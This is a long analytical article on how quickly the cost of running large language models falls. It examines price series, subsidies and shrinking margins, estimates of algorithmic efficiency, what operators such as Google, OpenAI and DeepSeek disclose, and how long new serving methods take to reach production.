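The comparison of o3 with Luna covers about 18 months and probably uses Luna's reduced price. PYMNTS reports that output tokens cost five to six times as much as input tokens. At Luna's old price, $0.0004 would have bought at most 80 output tokens, which is very few for reasoning about a difficult science question. At the new price, it would buy up to 400. Without the cut, the price would have fallen 145-fold instead of 725-fold, or about 28× per year instead of 81×. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*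 (Tabarrok, 2026) presents this example as evidence that models are rapidly becoming cheaper to run, but a factor of five probably came from the cut in Luna's list price.

Shorter records are even more sensitive to a single price cut. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, tracks the cost per task at a fixed score on Artificial Analysis' combined index. The cost fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, or 56× in under six months. If Luna set the August price, the fall would have been about 11× without its price cut. Compounded over a year, these rates give falls of more than 3,000× and about 125×, and neither is a sensible forecast.

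CatalystNeuro wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and check whether each had reused certain datasets. For the same level of capability, this cost several thousand dollars in March and a little over $100 in August.

Three years of data are much less sensitive to the cut. If the cut had its full effect on every series behind the 13× average, removing it would reduce the rate to 7.6×. Removing it would have less effect on a fitted line. With one price per quarter for three years and only the last price affected by the cut, the rate would fall from 13× to about 10.5×.

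OpenAI may have passed on cost savings, including an internal efficiency gain from June 2026, but lower computing costs are unlikely to explain the whole price cut. In MLPerf, seven months of software work on an unchanged chip raised throughput by 1.2× to 2.8×, well short of 5×. OpenAI also treated Luna, Terra and Sol differently, which points to competition among cheap models, although it could have found savings that apply mainly to its smallest model.

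### Subsidies and shrinking margins

Investors have financed large losses at AI companies, so prices might be falling because sellers subsidise their customers. Nils Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article and expected the curve to be much flatter if the calculation included those losses.

A constant subsidy would not affect how fast prices fall. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices fall at the same rate as its costs. Prices fall faster than costs only if the subsidy grows or the profit margin shrinks. Suppose a seller starts by charging twice its cost and three years later charges half of it. That change alone would lower the price 4× over the three years, or about 1.6× per year, with no gain in efficiency. A 13× yearly fall in price would then correspond to an 8× yearly fall in cost.

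Subsidies would have to become implausibly large to account for most of the decline. If costs had fallen only 2× a year while prices fell 13×, the ratio of price to cost would have shrunk 6.5× a year, or about 275× over three years. A seller that started out charging ten times its cost would then be charging less than 4% of it.

Prices for open-weight models provide some direct evidence. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, looks at Kimi K3, which he considers close to the frontier and which several competing companies host. These companies did not pay for its development, and customers can easily switch if one raises its price, so the hosts have less reason than a model's developer to sell below cost in the hope of recovering the money later. Wickham concludes that heavy subsidy mostly does not explain current token prices. Hosts may still accept losses to win customers,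 so their prices are an imperfect measure of cost.

Shrinking margins are a more serious problem than subsidies, since some margins were large to begin with. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that many proprietary models sold at a substantial markup in early 2025. Prices for the same model often differed 10× between hosts. A price series based on the cheapest offer can fall when a host with a lower markup enters the market, even if no one's technology improves.

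Zhu's data exclude discounts for cached prompts, batch processing and large contracts, and public records do not show whether these discounts have grown or shrunk. If they have grown, the prices customers pay have fallen faster than published prices.

Markups probably matter most soon after a model reaches a new score, when it has few competitors. The 75× rate in that period may include a large fall in margins. Two years later, many sellers can offer models that reach the same score, and most of the early premium should have gone. The later rate of 4.7× is probably closer to the fall in costs, though it still includes the effect of cheaper chips.

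## Estimates of the algorithmic share

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score can fall because algorithms improve, chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes and attributed a fall of about 3× a year to algorithms. Estimates that do not use prices range from under 2× to about 12× a year.

### From benchmark costs to a yearly rate

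Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a benchmark on each model by multiplying the model's price per token by the number of tokens it used, so a model that reasons at length counts as more expensive. They took each model's lowest price per token at dates from April 2024 to November 2025 from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' website, and the token counts from Epoch AI's records. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

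For each benchmark, they fitted

log price = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit counts a rise from 90% to 95% as 3.7 times as large as a rise from 50% to 55%, which fits earlier findings that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. β₂ is the yearly change in the log price at a given score, so the price falls by a factor of e<sup>−β₂</sup> each year.

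The main results use only "best-value" models, those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. The table gives the fall per year, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Sample | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style mathematics | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | Too few models |
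| All models | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) | 1.6× (0.4–6.9) |
| All open-weight models | 1.2× (0.6–2.4) | 2.7× (1.4–5.2) | Too few models |

The overall range of 5× to 10× a year comes from the top row. The SWE-bench result is based on 13 observations and is consistent with no fall.

### Removing competition and chips

Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should push its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open-weight prices as a fall in cost, and attribute the faster fall among other models to shrinking margins. They then multiply by 0.7 to allow for cheaper chips, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls 30% a year, and count what remains as the algorithmic share.

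| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all best-value models ÷ open-weight ones) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The factors multiply, so their shares have to be compared as logarithms. On that basis, algorithms account for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 48% on the mathematics test. The two algorithmic rates are close, but their intervals are wide, at 1.5× to 6.8× for GPQA Diamond and 1.4× to 7.9× for mathematics.

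### Old scores, new scores and the best models

Prices fall at different rates for different scores, but the regression assumes a single rate. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31× a year in the highest band and 1.7× in the lowest. The same adjustment for chips would leave about 22× and 1.2×. These bands include proprietary models, so competition may explain part of the difference. In the 40–60% band, for example, prices dropped suddenly without a matching drop among open-weight models. But open-weight prices also fell faster at higher scores. Like Roodman and Bye's 13×, the 3× rate is an average that depends on the mix of old and new scores in the sample.

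The cost of running the best available model rose 3× to 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the yearly rise in benchmark scores with and without controlling for the cost of running the test. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the rise was 1.30 logits a year without the control and 0.68 with it, so about half of the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. The difference was smaller for mathematics (2.6 and 2.2) and SWE-bench (1.1 and 0.89), possibly because reinforcement learning improved those scores without directly raising the cost of inference.

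### Whether open-weight prices track cost

The 3× figure depends most on the assumption that the lowest open-weight price tracks the cost of serving. A constant markup would not affect the rate, but a change in markup during the 19 months of data would. If prices fell from 2 times cost to 1.2 times cost, the shrinking markup would account for 1.4× a year, and the algorithmic rate would be 2.3× rather than 3.2×. If hosts sold below cost at first and later stopped, the true rate would be higher than 3.2×. The data do not include hosts' margins, so either is possible.

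Costs can also fall because a host gets more traffic. In the 30-billion-parameter example, doubling the batch from 12 to 24 requests would cut the cost per token by a factor of 1.75 with no change in the software. In an earlier version of their analysis, based on mid-2025 prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that large providers may have such economies of scale, but believe this mostly does not affect their open-weight results. That is hard to accept without data on traffic, because new customers lower costs most for small hosts with half-empty batches.

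Hosts also serve models at different speeds. A commenter on the earlier version questioned whether the lowest price is close to marginal cost, and the team agreed that many hosts still optimise for fast responses. Using the cheapest host for each model should reduce this problem, provided the cheapest hosts offered similar speeds throughout.

The team counted price cuts but left out price rises that occurred when cheap hosts dropped old models. This could make the decline look faster. They also assumed that open-weight models lag the leading proprietary ones by a fairly constant interval of a few months to a year. If open-weight developers were catching up, open-weight prices for a given score would fall faster than the underlying technology improved.

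### The hardware adjustment

The 30% figure comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). A 30% rise in performance per dollar lowers the cost of a fixed amount of performance by only 23% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3), so the correct adjustment is to divide by 1.3. This raises the algorithmic rate on GPQA Diamond from 3.2× to 3.5×.

According to Epoch AI, that figure compares leading data-centre chips at their launch prices, including a share of the server. A newer Epoch AI estimate covers the chips actually bought, weighted by spending. The estimated improvement from 2023 to 2025 is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The rate was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Most of the price data come from the faster period.

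| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Algorithmic rate, GPQA Diamond | Algorithmic rate, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (implied by multiplying by 0.7) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 30% | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| 49% | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| 100% | 2.3× | 2.3× |

The last row probably overcorrects, because hosts keep using chips they bought in earlier years. But all these figures measure peak arithmetic, while decoding depends more on memory, so the adjustment could be too small or too large depending on whether new chips speed up inference by more or less than they raise peak arithmetic. Epoch AI also multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a new chip's figure doesn't increase if it does 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones. If a host switches to 4 bits, the extra speed counts as algorithmic even though it required the new chip.

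The earlier version by Gundlach and colleagues avoided this adjustment by comparing old and new models at the same date, when all hosts could use the same chips. A regression gave a price fall of about 3–4× a year. A second method tracked the lowest price of open-weight models within each band of scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and gave 7× to 28×, with an average of about 12×. Both estimates leave out much of the gain from serving software, since hosts can run old models on current engines too. But they use prices per token, so they don't count the extra tokens newer models use for longer reasoning, which may help explain why the second result is so high.

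### Keeping only the best-value models

Without the restriction to best-value models, open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond fell by only 1.2× a year, less than the gain from chips. This rate is too low, and taken literally it would mean that algorithms got worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers optimise many models for goals other than low cost on these benchmarks, and that a buyer who cares about cost would not choose them.

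The restricted rate may be too high, because the lowest price so far tends to fall even when nothing improves. Suppose one model with the same score comes out each month, at a price drawn at random between $1 and $10. On average, the first costs $5.50 and the cheapest of the first 20 costs $1.43, so the lowest price falls 2.3× a year without any technical progress. A buyer would save that money, but the trend would not reflect better algorithms. The effect on the real data is probably smaller, since many prices already existed at the start, but a later model still has to undercut more models than an early one to enter the sample.

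The regression also treats repeated prices for the same model as independent observations. This probably makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

### Capability per parameter

Counting parameters avoids the problem of margins altogether. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same score. Density is that count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model.

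The researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a curve that predicts loss from model size and training data. They used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve that predicts benchmark scores from loss. They found a model's effective size by running both curves backwards, from benchmark score to loss to number of parameters.

They applied this method to 29 open base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants), using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The record density doubled every 3.3 months, or about 12× a year, rising from less than 0.1 for the first Llama in February 2023 to about 3 for models such as Gemma 2 9B. Tsinghua University's later *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* extends the data to April 2025 and reports a doubling every 3.5 months, or 11× a year.

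These rates are several times higher than 3×, but they measure something different. Halving a model's parameters does not halve the cost of an answer if the model reasons for longer or has a large KV cache. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions of their measure should count operations during inference instead of parameters. Their method also extrapolates from very small reference models, tracks only the record holders and relies on benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

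Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain largely to more and better training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Better data is an algorithmic gain in the broad sense, but training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes about ten times as much compute. Part of the saving at inference therefore comes from using more compute in training.

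Compression usually lowered density. Of the pruned or distilled models tested, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its larger original. The others can still be cheaper to serve, but they lost more capability than their reduction in size would predict. One possible reason is that they were not trained enough after compression.

The densing law also fails for factual knowledge, which a model has to store because it can't derive it by reasoning, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. The densing law would predict that accuracy at a given size rises by 1.29 percentage points a month, but across 100 open-weight models it rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

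This agrees with Inkling-Small's weak factual recall, but factual answers could still get cheaper. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's total number of parameters predicts its knowledge better than the number it uses per token. Such a model can store many facts while doing little arithmetic, although it still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters.

### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured power directly. They tested models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token on about a million chat and reasoning questions, then divided the share of successful answers by the chip's average power draw. A chat answer succeeded if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's.

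From 2023 to 2025, this measure improved 5.3×, which they split into 3.1× from models and 1.7× from chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1× as similar to their own result, but theirs is a yearly rate and the 3.1× is a total for the whole period. Spread over two years, it is 1.8× a year. A separate chart of energy per answer gives 3.0× over 16 months, or 2.3× a year. Both yearly rates are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' rate, so the results agree much less closely than the citation suggests.

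The 3.1× model gain is the rise in the best small model's success rate, from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. It does not measure how much less computation a 2025 model would need to match the 23.2% of 2023, or how much more an older model would need to reach 71.3%, if it could at all. The saving at fixed capability could be far larger than 3.1×, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the estimate from prices.

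The comparison has two other limitations. It divides by power, which is energy per second, so it ignores how long an answer takes. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided by energy instead, the contribution from chips rose from 1.7× to 5.9×, while the contribution from models stayed the same. They also ran one query at a time. On Nvidia's B200, running queries in batches of 64 gave 11 to 20 times as many successful answers per joule, a larger gain than two years of model improvements provided.

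### Pooling inference and training estimates

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines the price-based estimate with three estimates that concern training. He uses the resulting rate in a model of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or human researchers. The acceleration continues in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

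| Evidence | Log points per year | Factor per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight prices at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for chips | 117 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Training compute for fixed performance, 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Compute for fixed accuracy in image classification | 92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Retrained historical language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 9 | 1.1× | 1/6 |

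The weighted average is 92 log points a year, or 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives the inference estimate half the weight because it is the only one that measures the right quantity, but he criticises its quality. It covers only two benchmarks, a few open-weight models and a short period, and it uses prices to estimate computation. The training studies, by contrast, cover about a decade and count operations directly.

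He also thinks the training and inference rates agree, since 2.7× is close to 3.2×, but they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a model's size is roughly proportional to the square root of its training compute. Under that assumption, a 2.7× reduction in training compute makes a model only 1.6 times smaller, and so 1.6 times cheaper to run. Converting all three training estimates this way would lower the pooled rate to 2.1×. But training studies leave out quantisation after training, better serving software and shorter reasoning, so the converted rate may be too low.

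The lowest estimate, 1.1× a year, also has a large effect on the pooled rate. The study behind it accounts for a 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but a factor of 2,700 comes from changes that help more as models get larger. The pool includes only the remaining factor of 2.6. Leading models are large enough to benefit from both kinds of change, so the full gain, about 2.2× a year, seems more relevant to them. Using it would raise the pooled rate to 2.8× a year. The lowest estimate also lies well outside the pool's range, because that range reflects only the uncertainty within each study, not the disagreement between studies.

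Some of the gain counted as algorithmic may come from using more compute for training. Tadepalli also cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute by about 10× if they use 10 to 100 times as much compute for training, through distillation or by training small models for longer. At that rate, the tenfold increase in training text from the first Llama to Llama 3 could by itself have reduced inference compute 3× to 10×. None of the inference estimates corrects for this effect, which cannot continue indefinitely.

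### Dividing the algorithmic share

None of these estimates divides the algorithmic share among quantisation, distillation, sparsity, serving software and better training. The earlier version by Gundlach and colleagues comes closest, separating the number of active parameters needed for a given score from the price per parameter. Distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and longer training reduce the number of active parameters, while caching and speculative decoding reduce the price per parameter. Among high-scoring models, that price fell relatively little, which suggests that better models contributed more than better serving.

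The MLPerf results allow another rough split. On unchanged chips, offline throughput rose at a rate of about 1.4× a year for Llama 3.1 405B and about 2.4× for DeepSeek-R1. If hosts' software improved at the lower rate, changes in the models would account for the remaining factor of 2.3 in the 3.2× a year. At the higher rate, they would account for a factor of only 1.3. The higher rate is unlikely to apply to an established host because the chips were new when those tests began, but the range shows that the split is hard to infer from the total.

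A finer division also needs a rule for gains whose size depends on the order of the changes, like the gain from halving the KV caches in the earlier example. Researchers could average over the possible orders, but they would need the number format, batch size and software behind each price, details that outsiders rarely know.

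## What operators disclose about their own systems

Operators know the number formats, batch sizes and chips behind their prices, and a few have published results from their live services. These results reflect real traffic, including the quiet hours that benchmarks leave out. But most are single figures, and the companies chose what to measure and when to publish.

### Google's energy per prompt

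The most detailed account covers Google's Gemini assistant. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the power supplies of all the machines that ran it, including those for small supporting models that route prompts and rank answers. They divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh:

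| Component | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The total excludes training, external networks and users' devices. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres, as a typical benchmark would, gives 0.10 Wh.

Google's median energy use per Gemini Apps text prompt fell 33× in a year, from about 8 Wh in May 2024 to 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 23× to better models and 1.4× to better use of the machines. The 23× includes gains from mixture-of-experts designs, quantisation, speculative decoding and distillation into smaller models, but they don't report how much each contributed.

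The paper also reports that emissions mainly from manufacturing the machines fell 36× per prompt, because each prompt needed fewer machine-hours. Machine time per prompt therefore probably fell about as much as energy did.

### Why the median can fall so far

Google's figure is not the median of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. For each model, divide its energy by its number of prompts to get an average.
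2. Rank the models by this average.
3. Count prompts up the ranking until reaching half of the total, and report the average of the model that served that prompt.

The result can jump when traffic moves between models. Suppose a large model uses 4 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.2 Wh, and neither changes:

| Large model's share of prompts | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4 Wh | 2.29 Wh |
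| 45% | 0.2 Wh | 1.91 Wh |

Moving a tenth of the prompts to the small model cuts the median energy per prompt by a factor of 20 but total energy by a factor of only 1.2. A single model's average energy per prompt can also fall if its users start sending shorter prompts.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts, with very long texts or on little-used models, use enough energy to distort the mean. They acknowledge that any such measure is hard to keep representative and comparable over time as models and users' habits change. But they publish neither the mean nor each model's share of the traffic, so the effect of the model mix is unknown. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that their paper doesn't name the models, define a prompt precisely or give figures per token. He considers it safe to assume that newer models replaced older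 ones during the year.

The paper also does not measure answer quality. The reduction at constant quality was more than 33× if the answers improved over the year, and less if many users moved to a weaker model.

Newer chips probably explain only a little of the 33× fall. Google says its data centres deliver over six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years ago, or about 1.4× a year. The paper attributes the fall to software, but measured electricity use also reflects better hardware, and the paper lists Google's custom chips among the likely causes.

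The high starting point matters more. Elsworth and colleagues cite a measurement of 4 Wh per prompt for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that researchers ran in 2022 without batching, and Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt on GPT-4o. These figures cover different parts of the system, but 8 Wh is high compared with either. In May 2024, Google was probably serving the typical prompt with a very large model, or inefficiently, and so had unusually large savings to make.

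### OpenAI's halved costs

In June 2026, OpenAI engineers told colleagues they had found a way to cut the cost of running existing models by more than half, according to The Information, which cited one unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions. When the engineers applied the techniques to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, the number of Nvidia GPUs needed fell at one point to "a couple hundred".

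The small number of chips is weak evidence of how much OpenAI saved. If costs fell slightly more than 2×, the same traffic would previously have needed some 400 to 500 GPUs, which is also very few for a service of ChatGPT's size. The number is probably small mainly because OpenAI limits how much these visitors can use the chatbot. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumes for an H100, 200 chips cost less than $10,000 a day.

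The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* points out that the earlier number of chips, the techniques and the effect on the full product are unknown. Without knowing the techniques, outsiders can't tell whether the saving came with a loss of quality, as it might with more aggressive quantisation.

A month later, OpenAI reported in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that new kernels and related work had cut the total cost of serving by 20%, a 1.25× gain in cost efficiency. Better draft models for speculative decoding made token generation more than 15% more efficient. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model.

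If the two gains multiplied in full, they would reduce costs by about 1.4×. OpenAI says better load balancing also "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no number. Load balancing and the other changes would have to contribute another 1.4× to halve the cost, which is plausible, though the post does not connect any of this work to the June report. The published gains are also much smaller than the fivefold price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that cut the next day as a way of passing the gains on to customers.

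### One day of DeepSeek's traffic

DeepSeek's account doesn't give a rate of improvement, but it is detailed enough for outsiders to check. The company published it on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The account covers all requests to the V3 and R1 models over 24 hours. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the main figures, shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows are calculated from those figures, using DeepSeek's assumption that a GPU costs $2 an hour. Each machine has eight H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

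| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second per machine | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Machines needed, on average | 95 | 131 |
| Cost per million tokens | 6 cents | 30 cents |

The machine counts add up to about 227, which matches the average DeepSeek reported separately, so the figures are at least consistent. The input figures include the 56% of input tokens that came from the cache and needed little computation.

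At 1,850 output tokens per second, each chip performed about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on the model's 37 billion active parameters, excluding attention, or about 7% of an H100's 8-bit peak. Even an operator with very large batches and specialised software left most of its arithmetic capacity unused while decoding.

DeepSeek put its daily cost at $87,072. If it had charged R1's list prices for every token, its daily revenue would have been $562,027, for a profit of 545% of cost. The company called this margin theoretical because V3 was cheaper than R1 and many users paid nothing. The cost covers only chip rental, not staff or model development.

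The calculation is still relevant to the price records, because it implies that R1's list price was about 6.5 times the cost of the chips. Cutting the price to that cost over three years would make prices fall by an extra factor of 1.9 a year, so the concern about shrinking margins is serious.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, a company that runs chatbots with fictional personalities, described its serving system before DeepSeek did. Park (2024), in *Character.AI*, reproduces the abstract of the company's June 2024 post. The service was then handling more than 20,000 queries per second, or about 1.7 billion a day, which the company compared to a fifth of Google Search's volume. It attributed this capacity to a model design that greatly reduced the size of the KV cache. The post shows that by mid-2024 a company with heavy traffic had already designed its models around the memory limit on batch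 size.

AMD later quoted a Character.AI executive who credited AMD's chips with doubling throughput in production and halving the cost per token. These are probably the same gain, since doubling the throughput of chips that cost the same halves the cost per token. Character.AI also moved to a new data centre and changed how it split its models across chips, so the share of the gain due to software is unknown.

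### What company accounts reveal

Financial filings are less selective, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to report bad quarters as well as good ones. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. These disclosures show how much the company spends on computing, but not how much of that spending goes to serving customers.

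Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic earned about $0.40 per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the quarter to June 2026. Revenue per dollar therefore rose 5.2× in about five quarters, or 3.7× a year. This then fell to $1.72, according to Sacra, which lowers the growth rate to about 2.6× a year over six quarters.

Both rates are close to the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, but they only weakly support that estimate because the spending includes training. Suppose serving always costs 20 cents per dollar of revenue. A company that also spends $2.30 on training per dollar of revenue earns 40 cents per dollar of compute. If revenue grows until training takes only 28 cents of each dollar, the company earns $2.08 per dollar of compute. The entire rise could therefore have happened without any improvement in serving.

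The third quarter shows the opposite problem, because the price of compute in the cost identity rose, and that can hide any efficiency gain Anthropic made in the same months. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, more than the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports for the whole first half of the year. Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

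OpenAI's accounts are no more useful for this purpose. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises leaked audited figures for 2025, including revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. About 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. These payments depend on the price of the chips as well as the amount of computing, and one year of accounts can't show a trend.

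### Comparison with the 3× and 13× estimates

Google's 33× is about ten times the 3.2× a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, and two and a half times the 13× fall in the price of a fixed score. It does not contradict either estimate, because Google did not hold the model or answer quality fixed. The figure covers the typical request to one product over one year, from a poor starting point.

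The figure is still useful because it measures energy, so profit margins and subsidies cannot affect it. Machine time per prompt seems to have fallen by a similar factor. The resources needed for a typical request to a major service therefore fell very quickly at least once, which is evidence against the view that AI gets cheaper mainly because sellers accept larger losses.

OpenAI's halving applies to existing models, so it is fairer to compare it with gains from serving software alone. The MLPerf results imply offline gains of about 1.4× to 2.4× a year on unchanged chips. At those rates, a halving would take between about ten months and two years. If the June report is accurate and the saving extends to most of OpenAI's traffic, a single set of changes achieved roughly one or two years of ordinary progress. A saving limited to guest traffic would hardly affect the company's costs.

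Selective disclosure probably biases all these comparisons upwards. Suppose ten operators improve at different rates, centred on 3× a year and typically varying by a factor of two in either direction. If only the fastest publishes its result, the published rate will typically be about 9×. Selection on this scale would rarely turn 3× into 33×. Google's changing mix of models and high starting point are more likely to explain the rest of its figure.

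Google could resolve much of this uncertainty with data it already has, because its method requires each model's average energy per prompt for each day. If Google published those averages for two dates, along with each model's share of prompts, readers could see how much of the 33× reduction came from running models more efficiently and how much from sending prompts to different models.

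## Case histories of the lag from publication to deployment

Operators sometimes disclose which methods they use, but seldom when they began using them. To find out how long a method took to reach them, researchers have to compare the dates of papers, release notes and company announcements.

Delays in deployment raise operators' costs. Suppose the cost of a given result falls by two-thirds each year for operators that adopt every improvement immediately. An operator six months behind would pay about 1.7 times as much as they do, and one two years behind would pay nine times as much.

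Four dates describe a method's path into use:

1. First public description: a paper, a technical standard or a product announcement.
2. Working code: support in open-source software that many operators use. Here that means vLLM, except that FlashAttention reached PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, before vLLM existed.
3. First documented production use: the earliest public record of a live service using the method.
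4. Default use: people get the method without choosing it, because the software turns it on or the developer releases the model in that form.

The deployment lag is the time from the first public description to the first documented production use. The other dates help show what caused the delay.

### Methods that need only software

The FlashAttention project released its faster attention algorithm in May 2022. Within six months, according to its list of adopters, PyTorch had built the algorithm into one of its components and many companies and laboratories were using it. The list doesn't show when a live service first used the algorithm. On 15 March 2023, ten months after publication, PyTorch (2023) announced version 2.0 with a new attention function, which it says chooses automatically among FlashAttention and two alternatives. Programmers who called this function could get FlashAttention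 without installing anything else.

FlashAttention-2 came out in July 2023, and PyTorch announced its inclusion about six months later, on 30 January 2024 (PyTorch, 2024). According to PyTorch, FlashAttention-4 is still optional and requires a recent test build.

PagedAttention had no lag between publication and deployment because its inventors also wrote vLLM, an inference engine built around the method. The vLLM launch post is dated 20 June 2023. Everyone who installed the engine therefore used PagedAttention.

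Speculative decoding took longer. Leviathan and colleagues described it in November 2022, and DeepMind published a similar method a few months later. vLLM's *Releases* lists the first pieces of code in version 0.3.0 (January 2024) and describes the feature as "ready for testing" in version 0.5.0 (June 2024). *Looking back at speculative decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, December 2024) reports that several Google products used the method, including AI Overviews, the written summaries in Google Search. That report came 24 months after the first paper. AI Overviews did not launch until May 2024, but other Google products may have used the method earlier.

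The notes for version 0.5.0 also included a plan to turn on speculative decoding and prefix caching by default. Prefix caching became a default in vLLM's redesigned engine, released in January 2025. Speculative decoding still requires the operator to choose and configure a way of drafting tokens.

Prefix caching works with the operator's existing model and rarely slows it down. Speculative decoding usually needs a draft model suited to the full model, and it can reduce throughput when many users share a chip. By version 0.4.3, vLLM had a setting that turns speculation off when too many requests are running. Liu and colleagues note that many earlier evaluations used prototypes and a batch size of one, so published speed-ups were a poor guide for busy services.

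Newer drafting methods require training as well as code. LMSYS's *From research to production* (2025) describes how Google's Vertex AI platform serves models with EAGLE-3. The draft layer is 2–5% of the full model's size, but engineers had to prepare data and train the layer before serving it. The post appeared in December 2025, nine months after the EAGLE-3 paper.

### Methods that need new chips

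Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed a common 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, in September 2022. Nvidia's H100, its first data-centre chip with FP8 arithmetic, reached customers at about the same time. vLLM's FP8 support was ready for testing in June 2024, 21 months after the proposal. Red Hat reported the following month that FP8 in vLLM cut the time per token by up to half for Llama 3 70B, while most models kept over 99% of their accuracy. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with FP8 weights as the standard version, and served the model itself.

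The H100 was available for almost all of those 27 months, but engineers had to write fast FP8 routines, and many operators still had older chips such as the A100, which supported 8-bit integers but not FP8 arithmetic.

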